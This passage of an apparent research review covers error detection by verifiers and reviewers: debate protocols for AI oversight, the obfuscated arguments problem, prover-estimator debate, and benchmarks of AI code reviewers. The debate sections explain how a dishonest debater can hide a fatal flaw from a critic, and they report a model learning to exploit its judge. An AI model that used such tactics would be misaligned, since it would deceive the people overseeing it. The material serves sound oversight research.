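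On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, with mistakes that models had made naturally, PRO gained little. Using the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report, its combined score was within about a point of GoV's for all four models they tried. It made more difference on 450 medical solutions, half of them with planted errors:

| Model running the verifier | Origins found, GoV → PRO | Sound solutions accepted, GoV → PRO |
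|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% → 40.0% | 81.8% → 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% → 38.2% | 80.4% → 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% → 42.2% | 59.1% → 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.4% → 27.1% | 88.4% → 86.7% |

PRO found more origins than GoV but also rejected more sound solutions. With Llama, PRO was clearly better overall, raising the share of all solutions handled correctly from 50% to 57%. With the other three models, the two methods were within a point of each other on that measure, so PRO mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, as stricter instructions did for Gemini.

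The best evidence that looking back helps comes from an arithmetic task in which later sums depend on earlier ones. PRO scored a point lower than GoV on the smallest problems but higher on the largest, 56.5 to 46.6. The experiment used only one model.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from checking each step against the next. When Wang and colleagues removed that check, the share of error origins found in school mathematics fell from 68% to 59%. The largest drop, to 45%, came when they removed the final comparison of several possible origins in light of the whole solution.

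### A flaw that neither side can find

PRO works backwards from a visible error, but in some arguments no error is visible, even though everyone knows there is one. Researchers ran into this problem while studying debate as a way to supervise AI.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue about a question in front of a human judge, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In a recursive debate, one model splits its claim into smaller claims and the other chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to settle. A dispute about a large program might come down to which version of a library it uses, which the judge can look up without reading the rest of the program.

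Debate can save a lot of checking, but only if the critic can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with people arguing about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime by dividing the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 100 ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. The smaller of the two primes lies in exactly one range, so exactly one claim is false. The honest debater knows this but can't identify the false claim without making progress on factoring the number.

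If neither debater knows anything about the location, each of the 100 claims is 99% likely to be true, even though the argument as a whole has no chance of being right. A critic who challenges one claim at random finds the flaw 1% of the time, and one who challenges fifty different claims finds it half the time. If the dishonest debater then splits every range into another hundred, the critic has to find one false claim among 10,000.

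Confidence in individual steps says surprisingly little about the argument, because so much depends on how the errors are related:

| Errors in an argument with 100 steps | Each step is right | All the steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong, and nobody knows which | 99% | 0% |
| Each step may be wrong independently of the others | 99% | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% |
| All steps use one assumption, which has a 1% chance of being wrong | 99% | 99% |

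A reviewer who reported only "99% likely to be right" beside every step would write the same review in all three cases. The expected number of errors is also the same, at one per hundred steps. The reviewer has to comment on the steps as a group to tell the cases apart. Here the conflict set is the full argument, since any 99 of the claims could be true together.

Barnes and Christiano also give a method for building such arguments. To defend a false claim F, the debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argues for two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first step is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. Exactly one step is wrong, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each step in the same way with another uncertain statement, which gives four steps with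 one wrong, then eight. Seven rounds produce 128 steps, each with a less than 1% chance of being the wrong one.

### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

A judge who distrusts every argument that is too long to check will also distrust many correct ones, since these can be long too and may fail if even a few steps are wrong. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument says that it contains an error they can't locate, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. In either case, the judge hears one side claim that errors are unlikely and the other that they are likely, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be right.

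In the RSA example, the judge might still see the difference, because factoring is known to be hard and failing to find a factor means little. Barnes and Christiano agree and don't think the example would cause trouble in practice. They were more worried by the physics questions, where they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones. In the honest arguments they wrote for comparison, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single small claim to reach the right verdict, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

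Checking steps at random works if the argument is short, or if its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If there were enough time to check everything, the debaters could write out the complete argument and the judge wouldn't need a debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why writing it out is often impossible. A model may reach an answer by a short route that only another model can follow, while the version a person could follow is too long for the model to produce.

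Barnes and Christiano found a remedy for a related problem. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the honest debater, who had to pick one claim to dispute, couldn't object to the impression. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can dispute that instead, and so challenge a misleading combination of true claims. This doesn't help with a flaw that the honest debater can't identify.

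### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely it is that the true answer is yes.
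2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim under discussion into a fixed number of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. For three subclaims there are eight combinations.
4. A trusted program picks one combination at random according to those probabilities, and works out whether the claim would be true in that case. The result determines the score for the round.
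5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two models repeat the process with it. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the one that the prover can dispute.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The prover's score in a round is

rᵏ × s × (outcome − p),

and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Here p is the probability under dispute, the outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it doesn't, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number k counts the rounds still to come, and r is a fraction, so later rounds are worth more. If r is 1/4 and three rounds come before the human judgement, the four rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The prover also gets a small initial reward, here 1/256, if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

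The estimator therefore has to be consistent. If it assigns a claim a probability of 90%, then assigns the subclaims probabilities that imply only 50% for the claim, a prover that predicted "too high" gains. But the prover gains only by predicting the direction of the estimator's error.

In the hundred-step argument with one hidden flaw, the estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false, that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These statements are consistent. Suppose the prover then picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. Leaving out the weight for the round, it gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if the step is wrong, so on average it gets

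0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

The prover also scores 0 on average if it says "too high". It can do better only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is. The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, whereas in an ordinary recursive debate the critic loses if it fails to find it.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one result about honest provers and one about dishonest ones. Both depend on ρ, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

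The first result guarantees an honest prover an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of rounds before the human judgement. This holds even against an estimator with unlimited computing power, as long as the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows. A dishonest estimator must at some point contradict itself or the human judge. Later rounds are worth more, so the prover then wins back everything it has lost.

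The second result is that, for any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average score to

P(the prover's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover gets at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover that is right only 60% of the time gets at most about 0.0023 plus the margin, so honesty pays if the margin is small enough. It follows that if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover's best strategy is to answer almost all questions correctly.

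The second result doesn't require the prover's argument to be well behaved. The protocol deals with obfuscation in the sense that the estimator can still hold down the prover's score if the prover splits an easy question into impossibly hard subclaims.

The guarantee has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure for constructing it can't be run in practice because it needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for 2 subclaims, about a billion for 10, and far too large to be useful for 100, so a long argument has to be split into several small rounds. Finally, the theorem assumes that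 human judgement is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to later work.

### What the stability condition excludes

The estimator's defence against a hidden flaw also works against a sound argument. Suppose all hundred steps are right and the prover is honest. The estimator can again rate the conclusion false and assign each step a 99% chance of being right, as if exactly one unidentified step were wrong. The prover can correctly challenge any step's 99% as too low, but it gains only 0.01 before weighting, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion.

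Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's verdict has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the verdict on the conclusion is wrong with a chance of at most

ρ × ε,

however the errors are related.

Suppose 60 trials have tested a drug and 40 of them found that it works. The claim that most trials support the drug fails only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. If each trial has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong results among the 40 is 0.4. The chance that 10 or more are wrong is therefore at most 4%, even if the errors all occur together, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4.

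If a proof needs all of its hundred steps, a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly wrong, as in the first row of the earlier table, so ρ is 100. Any argument with q subclaims in a round is stable with ρ = q, because the conclusion can't change unless at least one subclaim does. The protocol is useful only if ρ is much smaller than q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs around ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with qᵈ for ordinary recursive debate with random challenges. For a proof that needs every step, the two numbers are equal, so the protocol has no advantage.

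So the new protocol solves only part of the original problem. Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are long and delicate, but prover-estimator debate rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe choice, and argue that people should in any case distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many uncertain claims. Their argument is persuasive for evidence from drug trials, but less so for mathematics, where long chains of necessary steps are normal. They suggest that models could instead write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

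The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained a related error. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of error in each subclaim separately, as above.

Nobody knows how many practical questions have stable arguments. A debater would often need several independent pieces of evidence for the same claim, and a judge may find it hard to tell whether they are independent. Questions about code may have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a prover that supports its program with many tests, so that the program is probably right even if the estimator doubts any single test. But adding more tests doesn't help if they all share a wrong assumption about what the program should do.

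### Experiments with debate

Recent experiments on debate in general are fairly encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares two training methods on mathematics problems with known answers. When researchers trained a single model directly on a judge model's ratings, the ratings kept rising but accuracy soon peaked and then fell, which means the model had learned to exploit the judge. When they trained models through debate, ratings and accuracy rose together.

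*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues its case to the judge without an opponent. Debate gave better results on code, logic and mathematics, but only when the judge was capable enough. In the successful pairings, the judges were only moderately weaker than the debaters, such as Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro.

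These comparisons measure whether debate makes answers or verdicts more accurate. Accuracy can improve because critics catch more of the errors they can locate, so the results are weak evidence about flaws that neither debater can find.

The more direct test, reported by Guan and Hou in *When Debate Fails*, had less encouraging results. They used the prover-estimator protocol to train language models on reasoning about long texts, using tasks whose answers a program could verify. They describe this as the first complete trial of the protocol. Although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. One trial isn't enough to tell whether the protocol has a weakness or training failed to find the estimator that exists according to the theorem.

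## How well do people and models find bugs that span several parts of a program?

In code, researchers can often say exactly which lines a fault involves and what a reader has to connect to notice it. As early as 1986, Letovsky and Soloway found in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* that programmers who saw one piece of a design scattered across a program tended to guess its purpose from nearby lines instead of looking for the other pieces.

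Here, "plan" means a technique that achieves some purpose in a program. A plan for adding up numbers sets a total to zero, reads each number and adds it to the total. When those lines are together, an experienced programmer recognises the plan at once. In a delocalised plan, the lines are in different parts of the program. One line might set a record number to zero, and another, much later, might print "Record not found" if the number is still zero. The first line means little to a reader who hasn't seen the second.

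### Guessing from nearby lines

Letovsky and Soloway filmed six professional programmers who thought aloud while changing a program of about 300 lines that managed a database of names and addresses. The program could already delete a person's record, and the programmers had 90 minutes to let users restore a deleted record in the same session. Three of them finished.

One programmer modelled his restore routine on the existing delete routine, which added 1 to a counter documented as the number of changes made during the session. He wondered whether restoring a record was a change, said "I guess so" and copied the line. But the main routine used the counter to decide whether to save the database at the end of the session. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his routine should have subtracted 1. In his version, deleting a record and then restoring it leaves the counter at 2, and the program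 saves a file that hasn't changed.

The documentation accurately described what the counter held but left out what the program used it for. The delete routine also set the current record number to 0, which visibly puzzled four of the six programmers. One of them traced the number through the program and found that the 0 was there to stop a search routine from reusing the deleted record. A more experienced programmer decided straight away that the 0 meant the record no longer existed. His explanation agreed with the documentation but was wrong, and his version of the program made unnecessary searches.

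The readers also missed a redundant check, as did the program's author. Two routines checked that the database wasn't too large. Each check looked sensible where it was, but the second could never fail because the first already stopped users from creating too many records.

Letovsky and Soloway believe that programmers are most likely to trust an unchecked assumption when it is plausible, when checking it would take a lot of effort, and when a mistake seems unimportant. Checking takes a lot of effort when the code is scattered, and a line that fits its surroundings makes a wrong assumption plausible.

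This study explains how readers go wrong, but it can't show how much scattering matters, because it had six participants and no comparison group reading the same code with the related lines together. The mistakes described above also slowed the program without making its results wrong. Still, the copied line is a good example of what reviewers face, because it looks fine in the restore routine and they have to read the main routine to see why it is wrong.

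### Three experiments on code inspection

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, applied the idea to finding bugs in object-oriented programs. These programs are divided into classes, which combine data with the functions, or methods, that work on it. Methods are usually short and often call one another, and one class can inherit methods from another, so a reader frequently has to look elsewhere to understand a line. They call a defect delocalised if the information needed to recognise it is spread throughout the software.

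One of the team's examples is a method that checks whether an email address belongs to a registered user. It goes through a list of users, gets each person's address and compares it with the one provided. To be sure the comparison works, a reader needs to know what three other methods do. The method as printed also has a local bug that a reader can find by reading this method alone. It sets the result to "false" when it finds a match, so it never recognises anyone.

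The definition covers only what a reader needs to recognise a defect, so a delocalised defect may be fixable by changing one line. The five garden formulas that treat feet as metres need five changes, but they wouldn't count as delocalised because each formula is visibly wrong given the question. The experiments therefore test whether readers can connect distant pieces of code, not whether they find every place that needs changing.

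In the first experiment, 47 third-year computer science students inspected code using whatever method they liked. The researchers then compared the features of 20 defects with the share of students who found each one. They had marked nine defects as delocalised. The unweighted average of the published detection rates is 51% for those nine and 76% for the other eleven. Eight defects were each found by half of the students or fewer, and six of those eight were delocalised.

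The size of this gap depends heavily on two delocalised defects that nobody found. Without them, the average for delocalised defects rises to 65%. All the students found one particular delocalised defect, so such defects aren't always hard to find. The gap doesn't depend much on which defects the researchers marked as delocalised. They also recorded whether each defect concerned a single method, a class or the whole system, and the average was 78% for defects within a method and 54% for the rest. But the 20 defects differed in many other respects, so delocalisation may not be the only reason some were harder to find.

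The second experiment tested whether a careful reading technique called systematic abstraction would help. Some of the 64 students used it, and the others read as they liked. Those using it started with the classes and methods that depended least on other code, and wrote a short specification of what each method did. When a method called another, they had to find out what the other one did too. A later reader could then consult the specification instead of rereading the code.

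Local and delocalised defects were equally common in the test, and the delocalised ones were again harder to find. Students using abstraction worked more slowly and found slightly more defects on average, but the increase was not statistically significant. The most promising result was that these students collectively found every defect, while those who read as they liked did not. This suggests that abstraction might help a team more than it helps the average individual, but the experiment did not test teams.

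The researchers thought abstraction had a weakness, because its readers go through the code in a fixed order, finishing each piece before the code that depends on it, while a running program jumps between classes. For the third experiment, they added a technique based on use cases, which describe tasks a user performs. To check how an airline program cancels a booking, for example, the reader lists several situations, such as a flight that leaves next week and one that has already left. For each, the reader predicts what the code should do and follows the calls from method to method to see whether it does.

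The researchers also wrote a checklist based on the first two experiments. Some questions concern a single method, such as whether it returns the right type of value. Others require comparing classes, such as whether a class replaces an inherited method when it needs to behave differently.

Each technique was used by 23 students, who looked for 14 defects, eight of them delocalised.

| Technique | Average defects found | Average false reports | Average time |
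|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 (52%) | 3.4 | 72 minutes |
| Abstraction | 6.2 (44%) | 3.2 | 77 minutes |
| Use cases | 5.7 (41%) | 2.9 | 82 minutes |

The checklist did best, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the techniques were equally good. That is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The checklist may also have had an unfair advantage, because the people who wrote it had studied similar defects in two earlier experiments. In all three groups, about two-thirds of the reported defects were real.

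The team did not publish separate averages for delocalised defects, so the checklist's higher total doesn't show that it was best for them. Abstraction had the most delocalised defects that more than 60% of its users found. Defects involving an omission were hard to find with every technique, and one defect was missed by all 69 students.

Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, recommends that teams combine at least two reading techniques, which is reasonable because different techniques were good at finding different defects. But all the readers were students who had never inspected code before, so the detection rates may not apply to professionals.

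### Bugs that got past earlier reviewers

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers would notice bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had found and fixed. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to an AI reviewer. The projects had accepted these changes, so any human reviewers had missed the bug or let it through.

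Four models reviewed 174 pull requests, first in a single pass and then with an added step in which the model criticised and revised its own review. Three other models judged whether any comment identified the known bug, and the table averages their verdicts. The last two columns show results with revision for the two largest categories of bug.

| Model | Found in one pass | Found with revision | Structural bugs (144) | Interface and integration bugs (19) |
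|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |

Even the best reviewers found only about a third of the known bugs. But the four models saw just the title, the description and the changed lines. They couldn't open other files or run code, which OpenAI's newer reviewer can do, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would do with access to the whole program. GPT-5.2 also wasn't OpenAI's latest model at the time, since the team used the newer GPT-5.4 as a judge.

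One of the bugs shows why the changed lines may not be enough. When Django, a web framework, deletes a database index, it searches for any constraint on the same columns that is marked as an index. Unique constraints, which prevent duplicate values, are marked as indexes too. If a table has both an index and a unique constraint on the same columns, the search returns two results and the program crashes. The bug is hard to recognise from the search code alone, because the search looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know how Django marks unique constraints. Adding one condition to the search fixes it.

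Pereira and colleagues do not report how detection varied with the number of files or places involved. The nearest comparison is between structural bugs (faults in the logic or flow of the code) and interface and integration bugs (faults in how components work together). Neither category was consistently harder to detect. There were only 19 interface bugs, so each one changes the detection rate by about five percentage points. The categories also group bugs by cause rather than location, so an interface bug can be a faulty call on one line, and a structural bug can involve several functions.

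The selection of bugs probably excluded many that were spread across a program. The team traced the lines that each fix changed, and kept a bug only if they all came from one pull request. They therefore dropped any bug where two pull requests were harmless separately but conflicted with each other, and the fix edited lines from both. Together with a filter meant to remove bugs that reviewers couldn't have detected, this rule reduced the full collection from 2,294 bugs to 584.

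Revision helped all four models. The instructions told them to look for bugs they had missed, including failures caused by interactions between changed lines. Checking for interactions is a sensible way to look for spread-out errors, but we can't attribute the improvement to that advice, because the instructions also mentioned many other kinds of bug and revising gave the models another attempt.

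The team also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer. The judges considered 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A developer could find most of such a reviewer's comments useful without knowing how many bugs it misses.

### Defects that human reviewers noticed

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on defects that human reviewers had raised. Their benchmark, MCR-Bench, has 2,269 tasks from pull requests that went through at least two rounds of review. Each task gives the model the current changes and the discussion so far. The model has to list the defects and label each one as new, still open, resolved or back after an earlier fix.

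On MCR-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score, 0.551, with a recall of 63%. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 56%, well above its result on CR-Bench, but the two tests are very different. In MCR-Bench, the model can read comments in which people have already discussed some of the defects. About 65% of the defects concern matters such as naming, layout, documentation and tests, not what the program does. MCR-Bench also excludes pull requests that later turned out to have introduced bugs, so it leaves out many of the faults that human reviewers overlooked.

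Four programmers examined why the models missed defects. They attributed 23.4% of the misses to dependencies between files or to effects downstream in the program. Another 25.1% happened because the model stopped mentioning an unresolved defect in later rounds, and 22.3% because it didn't understand what the code was supposed to do.

We can't calculate how often models miss cross-file defects from the 23.4% figure alone, because the rate also depends on how many of these defects there were. Suppose a test has 1,000 defects and a model misses 400, including 94 that involve several files. If the test has 100 cross-file defects, the model has found only 6% of them, but if it has 400, the model has found more than three-quarters, which is above its overall rate of 60%.

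The main results are broken down by language, defect type, severity and review round, but not by number of files. As on CR-Bench, the closest substitute is a category for interface defects, which covers how components interact. On average, the seven models detected 45% of interface defects and 50% of logic defects, and every model did worse on interface defects. This is consistent with cross-file defects being harder to detect, but the gap is small and an interface defect doesn't necessarily involve several files.

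Missing checks for errors and unexpected states were the easiest category for the models, at 56%, although omissions were hard for the students. This may be because a missing check has an obvious place, beside the operation that could fail. A reviewer can look for a check at each such operation, whereas nothing in the code may prompt a reader to think of a missing feature. Earlier comments that asked for the check may also have helped the models.

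### Searching a whole project

An AI reviewer with access to every file in a project may still fail to open the relevant one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested such reviewers on 265 known security vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects. Two were general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which can search a project and run commands.

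In the C and C++ projects, Codex found 66 of the 110 vulnerabilities and Claude Code found 65, or about 60% each. In the Java projects, Codex found 64% and Claude Code 82%. Specialised tools that combine language models with fixed procedures for analysing code often did much worse. One, RepoAudit, found two of the C and C++ vulnerabilities, and another, KNighter, found none.

The vulnerabilities were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of some of them. The models' recall on unknown vulnerabilities could be lower.

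Many of these vulnerabilities require a reader to connect separate operations. In a memory leak, a program reserves memory and never releases it. In a use-after-free error, it releases memory and later tries to use it. One agent found 68% of the memory leaks but only 40% of the use-after-free errors, and the other found 80% and 36%. The study does not report how far apart the operations were, so we can't conclude that distance explains the difference.

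The agents missed one memory leak in a file with more than 17,000 lines. A function reserves memory for a message by calling `nlmsg_new`, which is specific to that project, and returns without releasing the memory if something goes wrong. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new` as one, so they had no reason to look for a matching release.

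Li and colleagues tested how much this kind of knowledge mattered by giving four tools a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. They changed nothing else and repeated the test on the 50 memory leaks.

| Tool | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL (uses fixed rules) | 6% | 56% |
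| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0% | 48% |

With the list, Codex missed 5 leaks instead of 16, and Claude Code missed 2 instead of 10. This is good evidence that the agents often failed because they lacked a fact from elsewhere in the project. Once they had it, they usually found the leak. In Liu and colleagues' tests of false claims, however, listing the relevant facts made little difference, because the models already had all the evidence.

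Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they inspected all the C and C++ vulnerabilities that the agents had missed without the list, including the memory leaks. They attributed about 90% of each agent's misses to not recognising what a function did or not examining a place where the program called it.

The agents sometimes had the relevant code and still drew the wrong conclusion. In the image program ImageMagick, one function reserves memory at line 2770, may return early at line 2785 and releases the memory at line 2831. Claude Code saw the release and judged the code safe, but an early return skips line 2831 and leaves the memory reserved. All three lines are in one function, so the mistake wasn't caused by the difficulty of searching a large project.

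The study doesn't separate vulnerabilities contained in one file from those that cross files, but the ones the agents missed tended to be in longer files. Long files take more effort to search, but the lines that matter may still be close together, so this doesn't measure how well agents connect distant code.

Higher recall also came with false alarms, especially from Claude Code. On nine current C and C++ projects, 74% of Claude Code's 54 warnings were false, compared with 9% of Codex's 22. These rates are based mainly on verdicts by Codex itself, so they may understate how many of its own warnings were false. People checked a sample of the verdicts across all the tools and agreed with 94% of them.

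### Missing some of many local bugs

A reviewer can also leave bugs out of a report for reasons other than failing to connect parts of the program. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model plant one, three, five or nine security bugs of different types in ordinary code files. Five models, including the one that planted the bugs, then had to pick the types present from a list of 25.

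Llama-3.3-70B had a recall of 94% on C files with one bug, 62% with three, 54% with five and 46% with nine. It named all nine bugs in only 5% of the nine-bug files. If it had found each bug independently with a 94% chance, it would have done so in about 60%. The other four models also had lower recall on files with nine bugs than on files with one, in C, C++ and JavaScript.

Pushkar and colleagues describe this as giving up after finding a few problems. Part of the decline may have another cause: the model that planted the bugs may sometimes have failed to fit all nine into a file, so reviewers would lose marks for not reporting bugs that weren't there. The Python results don't show the same pattern, as Llama's recall rose from 51% with one bug to 59% with nine. Mistral's Python results are identical to its C results in every digit, which is probably a copying error. All five models are old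 by current standards.

If the effect is real, it calls for a different remedy than a conflict between distant lines does. A reviewer that finds four of nine unrelated bugs needs to keep reading, but further reading won't help one that has already read and approved two conflicting functions and needs to compare them.

A wrong assumption used throughout a program can cause either failure. A reviewer that stops after finding one of the five faulty garden formulas could find the rest by checking each formula separately, or by working out why that one was wrong and looking for the same misunderstanding elsewhere. The second approach is usually faster, and it also lets the reviewer tell the user what went wrong.

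### Bugs that need changes in several places

Spread-out errors also include bugs that a programmer must fix in several places. Program repair researchers often count the hunks, or separate blocks of changed lines, in a fix. The main results of these benchmarks don't group bugs by number of hunks, so they don't show how common multi-hunk bugs are.

Repairs in CR-Bench change an average of 8.7 lines in the tested set and 10.3 in the full collection. These averages don't show how many separate places a repair changes, since ten neighbouring lines can be one hunk and two lines in different files are two hunks. They are also likely to be lower than for bugs in general, because the benchmark excludes bugs whose fixes changed lines from more than one pull request.

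Even a count of hunks would be only a rough guide to the number of places that had to change. A developer who fixes a bug may also rename a variable or rewrite a comment nearby, which adds hunks that the repair didn't need. The count also depends on which repair the developer chose when more than one would work. In the earlier program, for example, the dates could be fixed in the one function that saved them or in the three that read them.

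CR-Bench, MCR-Bench and the vulnerability study test models only on finding faults, not on writing fixes, so they can't show whether a model that has found one faulty place would go on to correct the others. In the program CriticGPT reviewed, for example, fixing only the quoted line would have left the second function accepting messages without checking them.

MCR-Bench provides some indirect evidence, because it requires models to judge whether a developer's changes have resolved each defect. The programmers who examined the missed defects attributed 15.2% of the misses to a model accepting a partial fix as complete, for example when the fix didn't cover every path through the code. Some models were also unreliable about the status of defects they had correctly identified. GPT-5.2 gave the right status for 71% of these and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 80%. Across the models, about 16% of status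 errors were open defects called resolved, and 38% were resolved defects called new, which would send a developer back to code that was already fixed.

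## How can reviewers be designed to catch spread-out errors?

An answer with 40 statements has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, which are too many to check one by one. In general, n statements form

n! / [k! × (n − k)!]

groups of size k, so groups of four would add another 91,390 checks.

Each extra check can also raise a false alarm, as with the plot-hole checker that compared every pair of sentences. A reviewer therefore has to choose which parts of the answer to check, or reduce the answer to a short list of things that could conflict.

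### Searching for the conflict

He and colleagues use a program that searches selectively for conflicting claims. It first uses a model to check whether all the claims can be true together. If the model's answer is no, the program splits the claims into two halves and checks each half. If one half contains a conflict, the search continues there. If neither does, the conflict must involve claims from both halves, so the program keeps one half fixed while it narrows down the other, and then does the reverse.

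The number of questions grows roughly with k × log n, where k is the number of claims in the conflict and n is the total number of claims. Finding a conflict among three of 40 claims takes dozens of questions, compared with 9,880 for checking every group of three.

He and colleagues compared this search with asking a model to pick out the largest consistent set of claims in one go. On claims from VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the valid claims in one go and 96% with the search. With the search, the share of kept claims that were valid fell slightly, from 99.7% to 97.5%. In one go, the model had evidently detected an inconsistency but deleted far too many claims. On another dataset, FEVER, however, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without the search.

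The weak point is the first question, because models often miss conflicts in long texts. If the model answers that all 40 claims are compatible, the search never starts.

### Testing commitments together

The other approach is to shorten the answer before checking it. A reviewer can go through the answer and list its commitments, meaning the quantities, the order of events, the assumptions and the requirements that it claims to meet. For the visitor's afternoon, the list has three durations and a limit, and one check covers them all:

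2 + 2 + 1.5 ≤ 5.

This is false, so the plan doesn't fit. DoveScore does something similar for the order of events. Making the list also supplies the relations between facts. Models in Liu and colleagues' tests could use such relations but often failed to work them out.

If the commitments can be written as logic or arithmetic, a solver can test them all at once. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried this on sets of related questions. A program translated a model's answers into constraints, and a solver checked whether they were compatible. The rate of consistent sets was typically 0.30 to 0.35 higher than when models answered directly. The accuracy of the individual answers hardly changed, so a reviewer who marked each answer separately would have seen almost no improvement.

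*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses a solver to check numerical answers about company accounts. American companies file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels every figure with its meaning, period and unit. The filings also state which figures add up to which totals.

Suppose the question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in the 2025 financial year. The filing gives $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling, general and administrative costs. VeriFin combines these figures with the formula and the model's answer:

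x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, v = x₁ + x₂, |v − answer| ≤ 0.5.

All four statements can hold together if the answer is 62,151, but not if the model gives 57,467, the previous year's total. In that case, the solver returns a group of conflicting constraints, much like a conflict set in Reiter's theory. VeriFin treats the filing and the formula as correct, so it rejects the answer. It abstains if it can't establish the figures or the formula.

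Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on 600 questions, 92 of which Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered wrongly. VeriFin accepted none of those 92 answers, while four baseline methods accepted between 6 and 92 of them. VeriFin also rejected 46 correct answers and abstained on seven questions. Across six answering models and three sets of questions, it accepted no answer known to be wrong.

This is a strong result for accounts, but the test suited the method. The team built the 600 questions from totals defined in the filings, so VeriFin could nearly always find a formula. On 403 questions from another collection of financial reports, it abstained on 80 of Haiku's answers. Each answer in these tests was a single number, so the errors were local. The results show that a solver can combine several trusted facts to test one claim, but the tests didn't measure how well a reviewer could extract the commitments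 from a page of prose.

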